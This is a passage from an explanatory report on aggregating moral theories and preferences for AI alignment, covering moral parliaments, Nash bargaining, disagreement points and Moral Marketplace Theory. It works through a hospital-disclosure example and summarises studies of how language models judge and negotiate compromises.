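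It takes more computation, since comparing ten answers with each other requires 45 comparisons, while a reward model needs only ten scores. Training is also less straightforward when the target is an opponent that keeps improving. The guarantee covers only the exact solution, and developers often penalise a language model for moving far from its starting point, which would leave it somewhere between the lottery and its previous behaviour. An and Du warn more generally that properties like these are fragile when models learn them from data, and can fail without anyone noticing.

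Choosing answers at random can also be unfair. It is harmless when people disagree about colours, but a patient can fairly complain if their privacy depends on which answer the assistant happens to draw. So can the next patient, who gets a different answer to the same request.

The most serious drawback of a maximal lottery is that it can ignore minorities. Neither it nor Borda considers how strongly people feel, but under Borda a minority's rankings at least affect the scores. A maximal lottery always selects a Condorcet winner if there is one, however narrow its majorities. In the hospital case, the assistant always tells the sister if 51% of judgements follow information, but if 49% do, B beats both of its rivals and the assistant never tells her without asking her brother first.

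## Bargaining between theories

Nick Bostrom's *Moral uncertainty – towards a solution?* (2009) suggests that a morally uncertain person should imagine a parliament whose parties make deals, as real ones do, giving way on issues that matter little to them to get their way on others. In a vote on a single question, a 51% majority can ignore the other 49%, who have nothing to offer in return.

### The moral parliament

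In Bostrom's model, each moral theory has delegates in proportion to the person's credence in it. The delegates bargain and vote, and the person acts on their decision. Someone with 90% credence in egoism and 10% in total utilitarianism might give part of her income to research on preventing human extinction and otherwise live selfishly.

If a majority always won, the egoist delegates would have no reason to bargain. Bostrom therefore has the delegates believe that an option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes, although the option with the most votes actually wins. This gives even a large majority a reason to make concessions, and the person never has to act on the result of a lottery.

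*The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) develops this version and applies it to Kira's choice of dinner. She has 40% credence that only human welfare counts, which favours the pork pie, then linguine with clams, then lentil curry. She has 30% credence in a view that also counts pigs but not clams, 10% in a view that counts all animals, and 20% in a ban on pork. Newberry and Ord think the parliament would probably choose the curry, since no delegate strongly objects to it. But a deal on the clams seems at least as likely, since half of the delegates rank them first or equal first, another 40% rank them second, and only 10% object strongly.

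It is hard to say who is right, because the model doesn't specify how the delegates negotiate, which voting method they use, who proposes the options, or whether they are deciding about one dinner, all of Kira's dinners or her whole life. Newberry and Ord recommend Bostrom's voting method and leave the rest to common sense. They accept that specifying the model fully may be about as hard as working out the ideal form of government. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call the parliament "extremely underspecified", and make it precise by dropping the vote and keeping only the bargaining.

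### The Nash product

In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed a rule for what bargainers should agree on. It starts from a disagreement point *d*, the outcome that follows if they reach no agreement, and selects the option with the largest product of gains over that point. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt replace the bargainers with theories and raise each gain to the power of the credence:

$$N(a) = \prod_t \big(t(a) - t(d)\big)^{c(t)}$$

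An option is a candidate only if it is at least as good as *d* on every theory. Lotteries between options also count as options, and a lottery's score on each theory is its expected choiceworthiness.

The Nash bargaining rule needs no exchange rate between theories. If we multiply all of one theory's scores by *k* and add a constant, the constant cancels out and every gain on that theory becomes *k* times as large. This multiplies every option's Nash product by *k* to the power of the theory's credence, so the order of the options stays the same.

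For example, suppose two theories have equal weight. Option A offers gains of 4 on the first theory and 4 on the second, while option B offers 2 and 6. If we multiply the gains, A wins by 16 to 12. Calling A's gains equal is meaningless without a shared unit, although Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025) describe this result as a preference for equal gains. If we multiply the second theory's scores by ten, A's gains become 4 and 40 and B's become 2 and 60, and A still wins, by 160 to 120. A wins because choosing it over B doubles the gain on the first theory, while choosing B over A raises the gain on the second by only half.

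The role of the credences is clearer if we take logarithms, which doesn't change the order of the options:

$$\log N(a) = \sum_t c(t)\,\log\big(t(a) - t(d)\big)$$

Maximising the Nash product is equivalent to applying MEC to the logarithms of the gains. With credences of 0.6 and 0.4, a 2% larger gain on the first theory roughly makes up for a 3% smaller gain on the second. Splitting a theory into two identical versions makes no difference, because *x*<sup>0.3</sup> × *x*<sup>0.3</sup> = *x*<sup>0.6</sup>, so the Nash product avoids the problem that splitting causes for My Favourite Theory.

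Because logarithms flatten out, each further point on a theory adds less than the one before, which favours compromises. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt illustrate this with three options whose scores on two theories are (1, 0), (0.7, 0.7) and (0, 1). The disagreement point is (0, 0), the worst score on each theory. Suppose we start with the middle option and add a small chance *ε* of getting the first option instead. The score on the first theory rises by 0.3*ε*, which is about 0.43*ε* as a proportion of 0.7, and the score on the second falls by 0.7*ε*, which is *ε* as a proportion of 0.7. With credence *c* in the first theory, the change is worthwhile only if 0.43*c* > 1 − *c*, which requires *c* to be above 0.7. By symmetry, adding a chance of the third option is worthwhile only when *c* is below 0.3. Between 0.3 and 0.7, the middle option beats every alternative, including every lottery.

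MEC gives the same range if we treat these scores as comparable, because the options' average scores are then *c*, 0.7 and 1 − *c*. The methods differ outside this range. At a credence of 0.9, MEC selects the first option with certainty, while the Nash product selects a lottery with a two-thirds chance of the first option and a one-third chance of the middle one.

Newberry and Ord think a parliament can also find compromises that MEC would never choose. Suppose the middle option scores only (0.4, 0.4). MEC can't select it, since one of the extreme options always averages at least 0.5. But the Nash product can't select it either if lotteries are available, because a coin toss between the extreme options has an expected score of 0.5 on both theories.

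If the person can't randomise, the Nash product selects the middle option at every credence between 0 and 1, because each of the other options has a gain of zero on one theory, which makes its product zero. Even a theory with a credence of one in a million could then rule out its worst option. This is a form of fanaticism, although it comes from the choice of disagreement point and not from enormous stakes.

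### Where the bargaining starts

The disagreement point is what happens if bargaining fails, such as a strike in a pay dispute. When someone is uncertain between moral theories, no fact determines the disagreement point, so we have to choose one. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider three main candidates: the worst available score on each theory, the outcome of doing nothing, and a "random dictator", which is a lottery that selects each theory's highest-ranked option with probability equal to the credence in that theory.

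The choice matters because it acts as a second set of weights. Near an option *a*, one extra point on theory *t* raises the logarithm of the Nash product by about

$$\frac{c(t)}{t(a) - t(d)}$$

Each point of a theory's score is therefore weighted by the credence in that theory divided by the theory's gain over its score at the disagreement point. Lowering the score at the disagreement point makes the gain larger, so each of the theory's points counts for less.

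Abdullah's four grant proposals show the effect. Cash transfers score 10 if all species count and 10 if only humans do. Vegan leaflets score 20 and 0, disease eradication 15 and 9, and the rat study −50 and 0. The two theories have equal credence, and funding nothing scores 0 on both.

| Disagreement point | All species count | Only humans count | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst scores without the rat study | 10 | 0 | Disease eradication |
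| Worst scores with the rat study | −50 | 0 | Cash transfers |
| Random dictator | 15 | 5 | Lottery: 7/9 disease eradication, 2/9 leaflets |
| Funding nothing | 0 | 0 | Disease eradication |

As with normalisation, a hopeless application changes who gets the money, and leaving out dominated options has the same limits as a remedy.

The other candidates also have drawbacks. The random dictator uses the credences twice, once to set the starting point and once as exponents. Doing nothing is often itself a moral choice. If a hospital's assistant treats refusing to disclose a diagnosis as "doing nothing", it can never choose disclosure when even one theory with nonzero credence ranks disclosure below refusal.

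The choice of disagreement point can even outweigh a large difference in credence. Suppose a theory with 99% credence puts option A 1,001 points above the disagreement point and option B 1,000 points above it. A rival theory with 1% credence puts A 1 point above it and B 11 points above it. B has the higher credence-weighted Nash product, about 956 to 934, because choosing B over A reduces the likelier theory's gain by only about a thousandth. If we keep the theories and credences the same but use each theory's worst score as the disagreement point, the result is a lottery with a 99% chance of A.

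Greaves and Cotton-Barratt conclude that bargaining is somewhat more resistant to fanaticism than MEC but not immune. Someone who distrusts exchange rates between theories has little reason to trust disagreement points more.

### Theories that own a share

Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant propose a principled way to choose the disagreement point. In their Moral Marketplace Theory, an imaginary representative of each theory owns a share of a person's resources equal to that person's credence in the theory. The representatives can make deals. If they make none, each spends their own share as their theory recommends, and that outcome is the disagreement point. The bargaining uses the Nash product without exponents, so credences affect the result only through the shares.

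This produces the proportional giving that Kaczmarek and colleagues find intuitive. In Torn Up, the representatives have nothing to trade, so Jane splits her fortune 60–40 between deworming and soup kitchens, whereas under MEC she would give it all to deworming.

Splitting can also be wasteful. In a case called Procreation, Jane divides her credence equally between total utilitarianism and anti-natalism, the view that creating people is gravely wrong. She can fund a fertility programme, a contraception programme or bed nets against malaria. With *f*, *b* and *m* for the shares of her money that go to fertility, birth control and malaria, Kaczmarek and colleagues score her donations as

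$$U = 10f - 10b + 3m \qquad \text{and} \qquad A = -10f + 10b + 3m$$

where *U* is the utilitarian score and *A* the anti-natalist one. If each representative funds their favourite programme, the two programmes cancel out and both scores are 0. If they put everything into malaria, both scores are 3. The Nash product is

$$U \times A = 9m^2 - 100(f - b)^2$$

It is highest when all the money goes to malaria, so that is the deal they make.

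Multiplying all the anti-natalist scores by ten doesn't affect this result, because it multiplies every product by ten. Under MEC, the same change would send all the money to contraception.

With unequal credences, the deal favours the more probable theory. If Jane has 60% credence in utilitarianism, the scores without a deal are 2 and −2, and maximising the Nash product puts about 12% of her money into fertility and 88% into malaria. Funding contraception never makes sense, since moving equal amounts from fertility and contraception to malaria improves both scores.

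Ownership also limits fanaticism. *Wheeling and dealing* (Plant, 2022), an early version of this approach, compares two choices. In the first, we can save one life for certain or take a one-in-a-million chance of saving a billion. In the second, we can save a life or convert someone to a religion that has a one-in-a-million chance of being true, and according to which a conversion is worth a billion lives. Plant thinks it is no mistake to gamble in the first case, but that it is a mistake to choose the conversion in the second. MEC treats the cases alike, whereas a marketplace gives the religion's representative a millionth of the budget. The comparison is less persuasive to anyone who thinks both gambles are reckless or that neither is.

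Ownership fits better when the weights represent people who have pooled their own money than when they represent theories, because it is less clear why a theory should own anything. Annotators who rate an AI model's answers are in between. They are people who disagree with each other, but they don't own the answers the model will give to someone else.

Plant also worries about moral learning. He imagines a philanthropist with credences of 40% and 60% in two theories who expects that studying ethics would bring both to 50%. The first theory's representative would gain from the study and the second's would lose, so they would disagree about whether she should study. The case is odd, however, since someone who expects to end up with a credence of 50% should already have it.

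The problem disappears in a more coherent case, such as Gustafsson's example of the woman whose even credences will shift to 60–40 when a paper comes out. Each representative is certain that their own theory is true, so they see a 60% chance that the paper will support it and expect an average share of 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% after she reads it. If their priorities are unrelated, both would give up nearly 4% of the budget to have her read the paper.

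### Choices that can't be divided

Most moral choices are hard to divide between theories in the way that money can be divided. For these cases, Kaczmarek and colleagues use a lottery in which each theory's representative has a chance of deciding the outcome equal to the credence in that theory. Before the draw, the representatives can make deals about what they will do if they win.

In one example, a flood threatens ten giraffes in one mineshaft and 20 canaries in another. Blocking a shaft saves all the animals in it and drowns those in the other. Leaving both open saves six giraffes and 12 canaries. The person deciding gives equal credence to Peter Singer's view, on which a canary's life counts as much as a giraffe's, and Shelly Kagan's, on which it counts, say, a quarter as much.

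| Action | Singer's view | Kagan's view |
|---|---|---|
| Save the giraffes | 10 | 10 |
| Save the canaries | 20 | 5 |
| Block neither shaft | 18 | 9 |
| Even lottery between the first two | 15 | 7.5 |

Both views rank blocking neither shaft above the lottery, so the representatives agree to block neither. (Kaczmarek and colleagues list the scores for this option as 16 and 8, which doesn't match the number of animals but leads to the same deal.) Both representatives would prefer this option to the lottery at any credence in Singer's view between 20% and 80%.

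Often no deal between the theories is possible, and a lottery weighted by credence decides between them. Suppose someone has 10% credence that she should push a man, George, in front of a trolley to save two strangers, and 90% credence that she shouldn't. The lottery then gives George a 10% chance of being killed. One of the three philosophers finds this plausible, and another finds it "wildly unattractive".

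Their second version removes the randomness. The representatives bargain as if a lottery will follow, but if they can't agree on an action, the person takes the action most likely to win it. George is safe, and the threat of a lottery still encourages compromise. When no deal is possible, however, this version amounts to My Favourite Option, which ignores the stakes. It would choose the same action even if a theory with 40% credence regarded that action as an atrocity.

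Plant's answer is to let the theories bargain over time. He describes someone with 60% credence that eating factory-farmed meat is acceptable and 40% credence that it is seriously wrong. The first theory's representative could insist on the meat but would do better to accept a salad and ask for something later, such as more charity work. This seems a sensible way to account for stakes, but it works only if we consider several choices together.

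### One decision or two

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's main objection to bargaining is that the answer can depend on whether we do so. Jenny must choose whether to kill one person or let two die. She must also choose whether to give a million dollars to prevent human extinction or to support homeless people. She has equal credence in total utilitarianism and in a common-sense theory. In each cell, the utilitarian score comes first:

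| | Kill one | Let two die |
|---|---|---|
| Fund extinction prevention | 10, −10 | 9, 9 |
| Fund homeless support | −9, −9 | −10, 10 |

Under utilitarianism, killing one is only 1 point better than letting two die, but the choice of charity is worth 19 points. Under the common-sense theory, it's the other way round. If Jenny makes both decisions together, the Nash product selects letting two die and funding extinction prevention, which scores 9 on each theory. If the disagreement point is the worst score on each theory, she should choose this combination at any credence in utilitarianism between 5% and 95%.

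If she takes the decisions separately, she should toss a coin for each. When there are two options, the theories are opposed and the disagreement point is set at the worst scores, the lottery that maximises the Nash product always matches the credences. Two coin tosses have an expected score of 0 on both theories, which is 9 points lower on each than deciding both together.

This happens because the Nash product ignores the scale of each theory's numbers, which is also why it needs no exchange rates. In a single choice between two options, rescaling a theory can turn a difference of 1 point into a difference of 19, so the Nash product must treat the two differences alike. Only a second choice can show that 1 point is small by that theory's own standards. MEC with a fixed exchange rate avoids this problem. If we take Jenny's numbers at face value, letting two die and preventing extinction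 each lead by 9 points on average, whether she considers the two choices together or separately.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call this the problem of small worlds. Ideally, one bargain would settle every choice of a lifetime, but nobody can make such a bargain, and any narrower grouping of choices seems arbitrary. Newberry and Ord describe the same dilemma for moral parliaments and connect it with parliaments' resistance to fanaticism. When the decision is narrow, delegates have only the power their theory's credence gives them, so a high-stakes theory can't take over. But for the same reason, they can't concede a trivial matter to win an important one.

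Kaczmarek and colleagues reply that the grouping needn't be arbitrary. On their view, which they call "decisionism", a person's options are the plans she is able to decide on now. Jenny can easily decide on both matters at once, so she should consider them together, and doing so gives her the sensible answer.

It helps with Jenny's case as described, but if she will learn about the donation only tomorrow, she can't plan for it today, and killing one person is as acceptable as letting two die. Whether the one person dies would then depend on when Jenny learned about the donation.

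Plant doesn't think the problem counts against bargaining in principle, since planning a life is complicated even for people who have no moral doubts. In his example, a student has 40% credence that preventing human extinction is the priority and 60% that reducing poverty is. If she split both her career and her donations in those proportions, she would probably be bad at two jobs. If she plans her career and donations together, she can specialise in one career and give most of her donations to the other cause. The example shows why we should bargain over larger sets of choices, but not how large those sets should be.

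Normalised MEC has the same problem. If we give each theory the same range within each of Jenny's choices, the differences of 1 and 19 points both become 1, and her equal credences produce a tie. Normalising over all possible options would avoid the tie, but has the difficulties described earlier. The objection therefore favours MEC over bargaining only for people who accept a stable exchange rate. In their 2019 draft, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively judged bargaining inferior to at least one version of MEC. The published version (2024) leaves the question open.

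Decisionism would also have a strange consequence for AI systems, because an assistant that answers one request at a time can't trade one value against another across conversations, but the company that writes its policy can. The company could favour privacy for medical records and openness about how officials spend public money, which might suit people on both sides better than a separate compromise on each. But such a trade may not help everyone it affects. If it favoured openness over privacy for medical records instead, a patient whose records were disclosed would gain nothing from stronger privacy elsewhere.

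### Splitting the money or tossing a coin

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out that bargaining's apparent explanation of why people like to divide their donations is wrong. James has equal credence in two theories. On one, only his gifts to the poor do any good, and on the other, only his gifts to animals do. Each extra dollar does as much good as the last. If he splits his budget equally, he gets half of the maximum score on each theory. If he tosses a coin and gives the whole budget to the winner, his expected score on each theory is also half of the maximum. The Nash products are the same, so James should be indifferent between splitting his budget and tossing a coin.

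People who favour splitting would rarely be just as happy with the coin toss. They seem to want to be sure of doing some good, but the Nash product averages over the results of the toss within each theory before multiplying, so it protects against choosing the wrong theory but not against an unlucky toss. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt conclude that MEC handles the case better, because either further dollars do less good than earlier ones, in which case MEC can recommend splitting too, or splitting isn't really better.

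We could instead calculate the product for each result of the toss and then average the products. The coin would score 0, because one theory always gets nothing, and splitting would score higher. But this rule would also choose a compromise of (0.4, 0.4) over a coin toss with an expected value of 0.5 on both theories, which violates the weak Pareto principle.

The Moral Marketplace Theory doesn't solve the problem either. James's two representatives would be equally willing to split the money or toss a coin for it, and the theory recommends splitting only because the money is split if they make no deal.

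Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider one defence of the coin. If many donors in James's position tossed coins, their combined money would be divided almost exactly in proportion. They reply that this addresses how donors should coordinate, not what one uncertain person should do.

### Simulated bargaining in language models

*Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) applies bargaining to the people a decision affects instead of to moral theories. The paper defines contractualism as the view that we should do what those people would agree to under fair conditions. Working that out takes time and computing power, so the paper proposes that an AI system use less demanding methods when these are good enough. For instance, it could follow an existing rule or ask what would happen if everyone did the same thing.

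They use the Nash product as one way to define the ideal agreement. If method *m* leads to arrangement *x<sub>m</sub>*, and Δ*u<sub>i</sub>* is person *i*'s gain compared with not cooperating, the system should choose the method that maximises

$$E\left[\prod_i \Delta u_i(x_m) - C(m, x_m)\right]$$

where *C* is the cost of using the method. Simulating a negotiation is worthwhile if it improves the expected agreement by more than it costs. But subtracting a cost brings back the problem of units. Doubling the scale of one person's gains doubles the product and leaves the cost alone, so the same negotiation could become worthwhile without any change in what the person prefers.

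Levine and colleagues didn't calculate any Nash products in their experiment. They wrote short cases and decided on the right answers themselves. They used 130 cases to develop their prompts, and 240 others about situations that AI agents might face. One of these involved opening a collaborator's protected file when nobody could reach her for permission. In the easy half, breaking a rule would give a small benefit to the rule-breaker alone, so following the rule and simulating a negotiation led to the same answer. In the hard half, breaking the rule would benefit everyone, including the person the rule normally protects.

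Four language models each received four kinds of instruction: to answer directly, to find and apply the relevant rules, to simulate a negotiation between the people affected, or to decide first whether the case called for rules or a negotiation. All four methods worked almost perfectly on the easy cases. On the hard ones, applying rules took little text but was often wrong, while simulated negotiation was nearly always right but took the most text. Letting the model choose between rules and negotiation fell in between on both accuracy and length, and helped the smallest model, o4-mini, most.

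The experiment shows that prompts can make models spend more effort on unusual cases. It is much weaker evidence that models can find fair bargains. Levine and colleagues chose the correct answers to the hard cases by asking what a negotiation would lead to, so telling a model to simulate a negotiation gave it a large hint.

The hard cases also leave out the hardest kind of conflict, where one person gains at another's expense, because in all of them breaking the rule is good for everyone. If telling a woman her brother's diagnosis would help her and hurt him, they can't both gain from simply telling her. Any other agreement would depend on what happens if they don't agree, so a simulation of their negotiation has to start with an assumption about that outcome.

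## One conflict decided by every method

How much of a decision comes from the aggregation method, and how much from the weights? Illustrative scores for the sister's request make it possible to compare them. Suppose the hospital's assistant can give one of three answers. The full answer tells her the diagnosis. The partial answer tells her that her brother is stable and offers to ask him whether she may know more. The refusal tells her nothing. Each answer gets a score for information, for the welfare of everyone involved and for the brother's rights:

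| Answer | Information | Welfare | Rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Partial | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| Refusal | 0 | 2 | 10 |

The three values take the place of moral theories, and the scores share a unit and a zero, so every method can use them.

### Equal weights and audited weights

If each value has a weight of one third, the partial answer wins under six of the seven methods. The seventh, My Favourite Theory (MFT), produces a three-way tie because each value has a different favourite answer. The Nash product's disagreement point is each value's worst score (0 for information, 2 for welfare and 0 for rights).

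The methods agree partly because the scores make the partial answer a good compromise. If it scored two points lower on every value, it would only tie with the full answer under maximising expected choiceworthiness (MEC) and under the median. It would still win under Borda, variance normalisation, maximin and the Nash product.

Now suppose a developer takes the weights from a preference dataset. In the texts that Obi and colleagues labelled by hand, information seeking and wisdom together cover 67.71%, well-being 5.94%, and justice and rights 3.12%. Rescaling these three figures to sum to 1 gives weights of 0.882 for information, 0.077 for welfare and 0.041 for rights.

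These shares record what the texts were about, not which side the annotators took, so reading them as credences is a mistake. The exercise makes this mistake deliberately to test how much it distorts the results.

| Method | Equal weights: full, partial, refusal | Audited shares: full, partial, refusal |
|---|---|---|
| MFT | Tie | Full answer wins |
| MEC | 5.0, **7.0**, 4.0 | **9.2**, 6.2, 0.6 |
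| Borda | 1.00, **1.33**, 0.67 | **1.84**, 1.08, 0.08 |
| Variance normalisation | −0.07, **0.57**, −0.50 | **0.95**, 0.25, −1.20 |
| Weighted median | 5, **7**, 2 | **10**, 6, 0 |
| Maximin | 0, **6**, 0 | 0, **6**, 0 |
| Nash product, no lotteries | 0, **6.3**, 0 | 0, **6.0**, 0 |

Five of the methods now favour telling the sister everything, most of them by a wide margin. Maximin doesn't, because it ignores weights. The Nash product still favours the partial answer, because the full answer gains nothing on rights and so has a product of zero, however small the weight on rights is.

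That protection mostly disappears if the assistant can randomise. Suppose it gives the full answer with probability *p* and the partial answer otherwise. The expected gains are then 6 + 4*p* on information, 6 − 3*p* on welfare and 7 − 7*p* on rights, so the best lottery maximises

$$0.882\log(6+4p) + 0.077\log(6-3p) + 0.041\log(7-7p)$$

The maximum is at *p* ≈ 0.87, so under this rule the assistant would reveal the diagnosis about seven times in eight. The last term falls without limit as *p* approaches 1, so the maximum cannot be at *p* = 1, but the term's weight is so small that it has little effect until *p* is close to 1.

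If bargaining started from a refusal instead of the worst scores, the assistant would have to refuse, even with these weights.

### Where each method switches

The weight on information can rise gradually, with the remainder split equally between welfare and rights. The full answer wins once that weight passes the following thresholds:

| Method | Information weight above which the full answer wins |
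|---|---|
| MFT | 0.33 |
| Borda | 0.50 |
| Weighted median | 0.50 |
| MEC | 0.56 |
| Variance normalisation | 0.60 |
| Maximin | Never |
| Nash product, no lotteries | Never, unless the other weights are zero |

Under MFT, the full answer wins if information has the largest weight of the three values. Under Borda and the median, it wins only if information has more than half the total weight, because the full answer beats the partial one on information but loses to it on the other two values.

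MEC also takes account of the size of the differences. The full answer is 4 points ahead on information, 3 behind on welfare and 7 behind on rights. With a weight of *w* on information, it wins if

$$4w > \frac{1-w}{2}(3 + 7), \quad\text{that is, if } w > \tfrac{5}{9}$$

Variance normalisation raises the threshold slightly because the welfare scores are closer together than the others, and rescaling spreads them out. When lotteries are allowed, the Nash product has no single threshold. The full answer enters the lottery at an information weight of about 0.53 and becomes the more likely result at about 0.73.

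So the choice among the five methods that switch matters only if the weight on information is between 0.33 and 0.60, and the audited weight is 0.88. A developer who replaced MEC with Borda or variance normalisation to protect the brother's privacy would still get the same answer.

Moving some texts to another category doesn't change the result either. The audit's written definitions put privacy under duty and accountability, so we could count that whole category towards rights. The weights would then be 0.785 for information, 0.069 for welfare and 0.146 for rights, and all five methods would still favour the full answer.

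### When the stakes for rights are higher

A score of 0 for rights may understate what the brother could lose. Perhaps he has hidden his illness from a violent family. With the audited weights, lowering the full answer's rights score reduces its MEC score by only 0.041 for each point. It starts about 3 points ahead of the partial answer, so the rights score *x* has to satisfy

$$9.21 + 0.0406x < 6.20$$

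before the choice changes, which means that *x* must be below about −74. On rights, telling the sister would then be 84 points worse than refusing, instead of 10. If duty and accountability count towards rights, a score below about −13 is enough. A labelling decision that had no effect on the choice in the original case therefore has a large effect on how serious a violation must be before it matters.

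No other method that switched to the full answer would switch back, however low the score went. Under these weights, rights have no effect on MFT. Borda uses only the order of the answers, and the median is the information score because information has most of the weight. Variance normalisation shrinks the rights scores as they spread out. With three options, no score can be more than about 1.41 standard deviations below the mean, and multiplying by the weight of 0.041 reduces that to about 0.06.

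The Nash lottery doesn't change. If the full answer scores −74 on rights, the partial answer's gain over that worst score rises from 7 to 81. But this multiplies every lottery's gain on rights by the same factor, so *p* stays at 0.87, and the assistant would be just as likely to reveal the diagnosis even if doing so put the brother's life in danger.

MEC does better here, but only if scorers can enter −74. On a form with a 0 to 10 scale, nobody could record that one disclosure is far worse than another. If the form has no lower limit, a scorer who exaggerates can decide the case alone, which is the problem of fanaticism again.

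### What people call the best compromise

The hospital scores show what the methods do but not which result people would find acceptable. Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, tested this for the sum and the Nash product. They asked workers on the platform Mechanical Turk to advise a local health department on three proposals affecting three equally large groups. In one example, the proposals reduced the cost of a medical visit by these amounts in dollars:

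| Proposal | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 51 | 1 | 1 | 53 | 51 |
| Two | 1 | 101 | 101 | 203 | 10,201 |
| Three | 51 | 51 | 51 | 153 | 132,651 |

The second proposal has the largest sum and the third has the largest product, so the two methods choose differently. When every outcome was 1, 51 or 101, the methods disagreed in 162 of 19,657 scenarios (0.8%). When outcomes could be any number from 1 to 101, they disagreed about 17% of the time.

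The participants saw some scenarios in which the methods disagreed and some in which they agreed. Some participants saw only the numbers. Others also saw a bar chart whose total area represented the sum, a three-dimensional chart whose volumes represented the product, or both charts. Moore and colleagues gave language models the same scenarios, with written calculations in place of the charts. The table shows the results for outcomes of 1, 51 or 101, where guessing would give 33%:

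| Aid | People choosing the product's proposal | People choosing the sum's proposal | People choosing the proposal both methods favour | GPT-4 choosing the product's proposal | GPT-4 choosing the proposal both methods favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area | 76% | 12% | 73% | 83% | 45% |
| Volume | 67% | 18% | 64% | 93% | 65% |
| Both | 73% | 11% | 76% | 90% | 45% |
| None | 54% | 17% | 42% | 88% | 40% |

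People clearly preferred the proposals that were best by the product to those that were best by the sum, even when a chart illustrated the sum. Without charts, they often missed the proposal that was best by both methods, so the results with charts are better evidence of what they thought. The participants were Americans selected by a qualifying test, mostly about reading the charts, which only 646 of 3,239 applicants passed.

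It is less clear that the participants were following the Nash product in particular. Moore and colleagues also tested a rule that subtracts a penalty for inequality from the sum:

$$(1-\alpha)\sum_i b_i u_i \;-\; \alpha \times (\text{average gap between groups})$$

Here *u* is a group's outcome, *b* is its share of the population and α sets the size of the penalty. People preferred the proposal chosen by the product rule wherever the two rules differed. But when α was 0.2 or 0.3, the rules agreed in every scenario tested, so people's choices fit a sum with a moderate penalty for inequality as well as they fit the product.

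The Nash product also depends on the fallback from which gains are measured, which the experiment effectively set at zero. If the same proposals had been measured against a fallback 100 dollars worse for every group, the gains would be 101, 201 and 201 from the second proposal and 151 each from the third. The second would then have the larger product, by about 4.08 million to 3.44 million.

The participants were dividing benefits between groups of people, who can complain if they get nothing. Moore and colleagues note that the same mathematics applies to conflicts within one person's mind, but the assumptions may not hold there. The finding gives some support to using the Nash product for annotators who disagree, and much less to using it for one person's moral uncertainty.

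They also checked how often the two methods disagree in existing datasets. The rate was 0.7% for preferences from the Moral Machine, a survey about whom a self-driving car should spare, and 1% for a dataset of judgements about everyday behaviour. For Value Kaleidoscope, which lists the values for and against an action, the paper gives 15%, but its count of 1,521 in 98,694 comes to 1.5%.

The choice of method may still matter despite these low rates. In the examples from Value Kaleidoscope and the Moral Machine, the scores lie between 1 and 2. Over this narrow range, the logarithm is almost a straight line, so the sum and the product nearly always rank options alike. Wider scales would probably produce more disagreement, as they did in the health scenarios.

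### Language models as judges and bargainers

GPT-4 never chose the proposal selected by the sum in its 288 responses to the scenarios where the methods disagreed. Claude 3 chose it twice in 285 responses. GPT-3.5 was less consistent, and the older davinci-002 did no better than chance.

GPT-4 chose the proposal that was best by both the sum and the Nash product only 40–45% of the time, except when it had seen the product worked out but not the sum. This casts doubt on whether the stronger models share people's preference for the product, as they first appear to. GPT-4 did better than chance in the scenarios with a wider variety of numbers. It could also identify the largest sum or product when asked directly, so arithmetic wasn't the main obstacle. It may often have chosen the most equal proposal, which would match the product in many cases where the methods disagree but would be wrong whenever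 an unequal proposal is better on both.

In a later experiment with a different task, models seemed to lean the other way. Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, had 20 newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, assign question-answering and mathematics tasks to 12 smaller models of varying ability. The researchers treated each task as a job opportunity for the model that received it. They measured efficiency as the number of tasks solved relative to their cost, and equality as 1 minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality, so equal shares would score 1.

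Shi and colleagues conclude that most of the models had a strong utilitarian tendency. The models did distribute the tasks unequally, with equality scores between 0.42 and 0.64, compared with 0.82 for random assignment. But their efficiency scores were only 35 to 69, and a competent utilitarian would have scored much higher, since a simple rule that favoured the recipients with the best record scored 122. When Shi and colleagues multiplied equality by efficiency, random assignment scored higher than 15 of the 20 models. Poor allocation explains these results at least as well as a moral preference for efficiency does.

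In *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, Ali (2026) had one language model play three representatives, each trying to get the best result for its own group. One asked for a plan, another made a single offer, and all three voted. In 12 games with GPT-4.1, each played under two message conditions, majority rule passed 15 of 24 offers, each at one group's expense. When every representative had a veto, only two offers passed, and both benefited everyone.

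A veto protects each group from doing worse than the fallback, but the representatives can miss good deals. In 60 games with another model, Qwen3-Next-80B, two of the four plans were better for everyone, and in every game a representative asked for one of them. But the proposer secured a deal that helped everyone in only 6 games. When Ali showed it how many groups would gain from each plan, this rose to 31. Picking a plan at random would offer a mutual gain half the time, so the first result is a reason not to treat a model's simulated negotiation as the solution to a bargaining problem.

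### Comparing rules on people's own preferences

The studies discussed so far supply the outcomes or payoffs. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates people's preferences from their choices. One of its four datasets, Community Alignment, contains 2,387 annotators' choices between answers from language models. The paper describes each answer by 15 features and estimates how much each annotator valued each feature. It measures a person's welfare by how much better the system's choices are for that person than choosing between the two answers at random.

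Wojtowicz and colleagues compared the rule that maximises total welfare with standard RLHF and with a random dictatorship, which follows one randomly selected person. Under all three, some annotators ended up worse off than if the system had chosen at random. A fourth rule maximised total welfare while keeping everyone above a chosen floor. It prevented the largest losses, but average welfare fell as the floor rose. The researchers traced this decline to a small number of people whose preferences could be accommodated only with large welfare losses for everyone else.

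The floor works by changing the weights. If person *n* starts with weight *w<sub>n</sub>* and has preferences θ<sub>*n*</sub>, the system acts as if it were maximising the total for

$$\sum_n (w_n + \eta_n)\,\theta_n$$

where η<sub>*n*</sub> is positive only for people who would otherwise fall below the floor. This is a compromise between MEC and maximin: the weights still matter, but the system cannot sacrifice anyone beyond a set limit. In the hospital case, requiring a score of at least 5 on rights would rule out the full answer at any weights. The developer would still have to justify the 5.

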